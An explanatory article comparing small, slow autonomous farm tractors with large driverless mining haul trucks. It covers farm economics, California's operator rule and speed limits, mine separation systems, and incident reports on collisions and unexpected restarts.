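Some farm engineers want to replace one large tractor with several small, slow ones that drive themselves. Mining companies instead use driverless haul trucks that can weigh around 500 tonnes loaded, and run them at full power on sites where the company decides who may enter.

### Why wages made tractors big

When a farmer pays a driver by the hour, a tractor that covers twice as much land in an hour halves the wages per hectare. Without a driver, "the motivation for large farm machines almost disappears", says Karl Behrendt, an agricultural economist, in Harper Adams University's *Economic analysis of Hands Free Hectare set to be presented*. In the Hands Free Hectare project, the English university grew grain with a small conventional tractor converted to drive itself.

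Small machines have advantages besides safety. They compact the soil less, which can raise yields, and if one breaks down the others keep working. They also suit small, irregular fields. Abdullah Al-Amin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimate in *Economics of Field Size for Autonomous Crop Machines* that driverless machines cut the cost of growing wheat in such fields by £21 to £40 a ton. Larger tractors with drivers, of 112 and 221 kilowatts, were unprofitable there. According to Harper Adams University's *Autonomous arable crop production is both technically and economically feasible*, driverless machines of this kind would let medium-sized farms produce crops at close to the lowest possible unit cost.

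Even a small tractor like the one in the project weighs more than a tonne, and at walking pace it can kill someone by driving over them.

### Hectares per day

A slow machine wastes less money when the farmer pays no driver, because it can work longer days to make up for its low speed. *How Will Regulation Influence Commercial Viability of Autonomous Equipment* (Shockley, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a driver works up to 13 hours a day and a robot 22, with two hours left for maintenance. The robot is a 38-horsepower tractor costing $19,500, plus about $12,000 for self-driving equipment.

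The robot pulls a planter 10 feet (3.05 metres) wide at 5 mph (8 km/h). Turning, refilling and other delays cut its output to 70% of what it would otherwise be, so it plants about 1.7 hectares an hour. The table shows how much the same tractor and planter could plant in a day at different speeds.

| Who drives | Speed | Hours per day | Hectares planted per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 mph | 13 | 22 |
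| Robot | 5 mph | 22 | 38 |
| Robot | 3 mph | 22 | 23 |
| Robot | 2 mph | 22 | 15 |
| Person | 2 mph | 13 | 9 |

At 3 mph the robot plants as much in a day as a person does at 5 mph, with 64% less kinetic energy. At 2 mph, 60% slower than the person, it plants only 32% less. Some human labour remains, because someone still has to bring the robot seed, even at night.

The slow robot also does far less work than the same robot at full speed. The farmer can make up the difference by buying more robots. In the model, each robot costs about $77,000 with a planter, a sprayer and a fertiliser spreader.

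Working more hours a day helps least when the weather allows only a few days for a job. Suppose a farmer has 425 hectares of corn to plant and the ground is dry enough on four days a week. One robot would finish in just under three weeks at 5 mph but would need seven weeks at 2 mph, and much of the crop would be planted late. The robot would normally spray at 8 mph, so a 2 mph cap slows spraying even more, making it take four times as long.

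### Two rules on a Kentucky grain farm

Shockley and colleagues used a computer model of a corn and soybean farm in western Kentucky to test a 2 mph speed limit and a requirement for an on-site supervisor, two rules based on California's law. They used the model to find the machines and planting dates that earned the most. On a farm of 2,100 acres (850 hectares), the best choice with a driver was a 130-horsepower tractor, which made a profit of $691,278 a year before deducting the cost of land, management and overheads. The table compares the robots' results with that figure.

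| Rule | Robots bought | Change in returns, no other benefits | Change in returns, with higher yields and lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +4.1% | +20.8% |
| One supervisor for all the robots | 3 | +3.0% | +19.7% |
| One supervisor per robot | 2 | +1.6% | +18.3% |
| 2 mph | 4 | −2.1% | +14.5% |
| 2 mph and one supervisor for all | 5 | −4.1% | +12.6% |
| 2 mph and one supervisor per robot | 4 | −11.2% | +5.4% |

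The last column assumes that lighter machines raise yields by 7% and that more precise application cuts spending on seed, nitrogen and pesticides by 10%. Both assumptions are generous. The 7% comes from an estimate of Kentucky farmers' losses from compaction, so it implies that the robots would cause none of that damage and the ordinary tractor all of it. The column without these benefits is a safer guide, and in that column the speed limit alone makes a driver the better choice.

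Without full-time supervision, the speed limit costs this farm about $43,000 a year. If a paid supervisor has to watch each robot, the limit costs about $88,000, because slower robots need two and a half to four times as many hours to do the same work. These figures are good support for the argument about wages, that slowness is fairly cheap when nobody is paid for the machine's hours but becomes expensive again when a rule requires a paid person beside it. Even with four robots instead of two, the farm planted some of its crop late and lost a little yield.

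Smaller farms had more to gain per acre. On 500 acres (about 200 hectares), unrestricted robots added almost $33 an acre, compared with $14 on the 2,100-acre farm. With both rules and both extra benefits, the advantage was $43 an acre on the small farm and $18 on the larger one. Results for a farm of about 3,000 acres were similar to those for the 2,100-acre one, but it needed six robots when the speed limit applied.

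British research suggests the opposite about farm size. Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons to Be Learned in Adoption of Autonomous Equipment for Field Crops*, report that full-time supervision on site would almost eliminate the gains for small and medium farms and increase the advantage of large ones. The two results partly agree, because the small Kentucky farm also did better with a driver when both rules applied without the extra benefits.

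Neither study counts injuries, so they show what the rules cost but not whether they are worth it. The American truck-limiter proposal's figure of about $11 million per life saved allows a rough check. At $43,000 per farm, the 2 mph limit would have to prevent one death a year for every 250 or so farms like this one to justify its cost. If two people work on each farm, that is about 200 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, roughly ten times the current death rate in American agriculture. The limit looks far too strict for a Kentucky grain farm, where the fields are nearly always empty, unless the robots are extraordinarily dangerous. This estimate leaves out non-fatal injuries, and the result could be different in a Californian lettuce field where a crew of 30 works among the rows.

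### California's rule

California requires an operator at the controls of any farm machine that moves under its own power. The rule dates from the 1970s and was meant to stop tractors from rolling over and drivers from jumping off moving ones. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, reports that the operator may stand elsewhere if they can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, and keep the machine to 2 mph. This is stricter than anything in the Kentucky model, because one person cannot stay within 10 feet of four robots spread across a field.

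At 2 mph a tractor covers 0.9 metres a second, which gives the operator time to reach the controls. A worker with their back to the tractor depends on the operator noticing them, and a driverless machine would need sensors to detect them.

The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has twice refused to change the rule. It turned down an association of equipment manufacturers in 2019. In June 2022 it voted four to three to reject a petition from Monarch, a Californian maker of tractors that can run without a driver, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). The board wanted to wait for results from Monarch's trial, which the state had authorised in August 2021 for two employers and for up to five years unless extended. In November 2025 Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers.

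In 2024 Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rule, said farmers could use driverless tractors if no workers were in the danger zone. The farm-policy publication Agri-Pulse calls this "essentially limiting robots to empty fields". The California Farm Bureau replied that much farm work requires people nearby (*CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, Western Livestock Journal).

An advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and academics then met three times, most recently in August 2025. Agri-Pulse reports that staff drew up four options:

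- allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- require the state to approve each machine before sale, and companies to report accidents and near misses
- make no new rule

The first option limits what the machine can do, like the restriction that lets light drones fly over people. It would exclude many of the models companies sell, since commercial models run at 8 to 12 mph, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*. The third option requires the state to evaluate the controller, and growers doubt that the agency has enough staff to do that quickly.

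By the end of August 2026 the board had not begun formal rulemaking. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California farms and that the law prevents anyone from collecting it. He has a point, but growers can still record how often a robot leaves its row or fails to stop in an empty field. They can't learn there how well it notices people, which is what the unions most want to know. Other states allow these machines, but the committee found almost no injury data from anywhere, because accident reports don't separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones.

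Some growers use machines that are small and slow and also keep them apart from people. Near Hopland, north of San Francisco, six robots from Saga Robotics treat 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light to control mildew. Each weighs about 900 pounds (410 kilograms), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a sprayer. They also work after dark, when the vineyard is empty. Night work makes the slow machines worthwhile and separates them from people, though a person in the field still controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks night work of this kind fits the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed it.

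### How a mine keeps its trucks apart from people

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, often around the clock. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The number has grown quickly since. By July 2026, one Chinese company, CiDi, had more than 1,700 driverless vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*).

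These sites are closed to the public, but people still drive around them in water carts that damp down the dust, graders that repair the roads, and supervisors' pickups. The control system gives each truck a "permission line", the stretch of road it is about to use, and draws a safety bubble around every vehicle with a driver. If a vehicle crosses the line, the truck brakes. Drivers can follow the trucks on a screen. A truck that loses contact with the network stops.

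Limiting the trucks themselves would be impractical. A 500-tonne truck at 40 km/h has about 31 million joules of kinetic energy, over 200 times as much as a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h. To have no more energy than the car, it would have to travel at 2.7 km/h. Its force is just as hard to limit, because a truck too weak to drive over a pickup could not get out of the pit. When fully loaded, it needs about 600,000 newtons, the weight of 24 pickups, to climb the 7-degree ramp mentioned in one incident report.

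Mines have mostly automated their big trucks, although saving drivers' wages should favour smaller ones, as it does on farms. At Roy Hill in Western Australia, 78 trucks converted to run without drivers have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). One likely reason for keeping trucks big is that smaller ones would add traffic. Splitting a 290-tonne load into ten loads of 29 tonnes would mean ten times as many trips past the same excavator and through the same junctions.

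### More hours, lower costs

The mining company Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours (8% of a year) more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. Earlier figures in iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains* were similar, with productivity 12% higher and costs 13% lower. All of these figures come from the company, which had an incentive to show a return on its investment, though it also kept buying the trucks.

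None of the figures gives a separate cost for keeping people out. The mine needs a control room, wireless coverage everywhere a truck goes, a screen and transmitter in every other vehicle, and marked junctions that match the map in the control system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues warn mines not to underestimate the training, which has to reach everyone the system affects and continue as the software changes. Trucks also stop whenever someone crosses a permission line. The 700 hours remained after these stops, so keeping people and trucks apart did not cancel the gain in working time.

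### Is a closed mine safer?

The evidence that driverless mine trucks are safer is encouraging but less clear than its summaries suggest. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the rate of haul-truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. They cite *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), which reports a much smaller difference. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours, and driverless trucks averaged 866, or 11% fewer.

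Both figures can be true. The first compares the mine with itself over time, when roads, procedures and software may all have improved, while the second compares driverless trucks with ordinary ones over the whole period. The second is the fairer test of automation, but it counts incidents of every severity, and a truck that stops for a fallen rock is less serious than one that hits a pickup. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the risks instead of removing them. The most common hazard was inattentive drivers with ordinary trucks and the condition of the road with driverless ones.

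A driverless truck has no driver to injure, however badly its controller performs. In March 2019 two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar, one travelling at 27 km/h and the other at 14 km/h, Mining Technology reports. Nobody was hurt because nobody was in either truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 incidents in Western Australia from 2010 to 2021. Ten involved trucks sliding on wet roads, and one truck rolled onto its side.

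### When separation fails

The most common of those 53 incidents was a vehicle with a driver crossing a truck's permission line, which happened 18 times and ended in a collision seven times. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one. A controller sent a truck around a turning loop that existed in the software but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not expect the truck to turn. The truck detected the cart but was doing about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

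If a loaded haul truck bumps a 2.5-tonne pickup at 5 km/h, the blow is mild, with about 2,400 joules available to damage the two vehicles. But the truck is so much heavier that it hardly slows down, and if it keeps going it climbs over the pickup. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) describes such an accident in Queensland, where a large truck reversed over a light vehicle with two workers inside. The report doesn't mention whether the truck had a driver, but the workers were in the same danger either way.

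Lower speed can still help by preventing a collision. If a truck reacts in one second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 12 metres from 20. Slowing to 20 km/h for 100 metres at a junction adds about 9 seconds. With four junctions on a 25-minute round trip, the mine would lose about 2% of its output, which seems a small loss for slowing trucks where they are most likely to meet people. Slowing down would help less on a wet ramp, where braking can lock the wheels and make the truck slide.

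Several of the worst incidents happened when a stopped truck started again. When a communications trailer failed at a mine in Western Australia in 2021, two trucks stopped because vehicles near them had lost contact, according to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator. Staff thought the trucks themselves had lost contact and sent two workers to drive them away by hand. When someone deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, its safety bubble disappeared and both trucks started moving again as the workers were about to climb aboard. The trucks sounded their horns twice. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. Neither truck had detected the person beside it.

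In February 2019 a truck elsewhere in the state reversed into a parked one after its wireless connection returned. At Goonyella, a Queensland coal mine, an excavator operator got out of his cab during a communications failure. The connection came back while he was returning, and a truck hit the excavator, according to Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*. Stopping on a lost signal is a sensible rule, but people then go out to a machine that still has full power and can set off without anyone's approval. A worker needs to lock the truck out before approaching it, so that it cannot move.

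People also become less careful around machines that always stop. One pickup driver went straight through a junction less than 10 metres from a turning truck, which braked. The driver never reported it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and point out that the same behaviour on a slippery road could kill someone. Supervisors can become careless too. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who entered a controlled area without following the procedure and met a loaded truck on a ramp.

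### Where each answer can work

Small, slow machines suit work that several of them can share and spread over long days, such as most weeding, mowing and treating vines for mildew. They don't suit moving 290 tonnes of ore up a ramp or harvesting a whole farm before a storm.

Separation requires someone with authority to keep people out. A mining company employs or licenses everyone on site, can put a transmitter in every vehicle, and can dismiss a driver who ignores the rules. It also earns enough from each truck to pay for the network and control room. A farmer owns the field but has less control over who enters it. In England, public footpaths cross many fields, and anyone may walk along them at any hour.

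Nobody has that authority on a public road, where people include children, drunk drivers and visitors who have never heard of a permission line. A city cannot make them all carry transmitters. Motorways come closest to separating traffic this way, since they ban pedestrians and cyclists, but automated cars still share them with human drivers. Giving driverless vehicles their own lanes would take space from everyone else, and those lanes would still have to cross other streets.

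In a home, separation works only for jobs that a robot can do while everyone is elsewhere, such as cleaning the kitchen at night.
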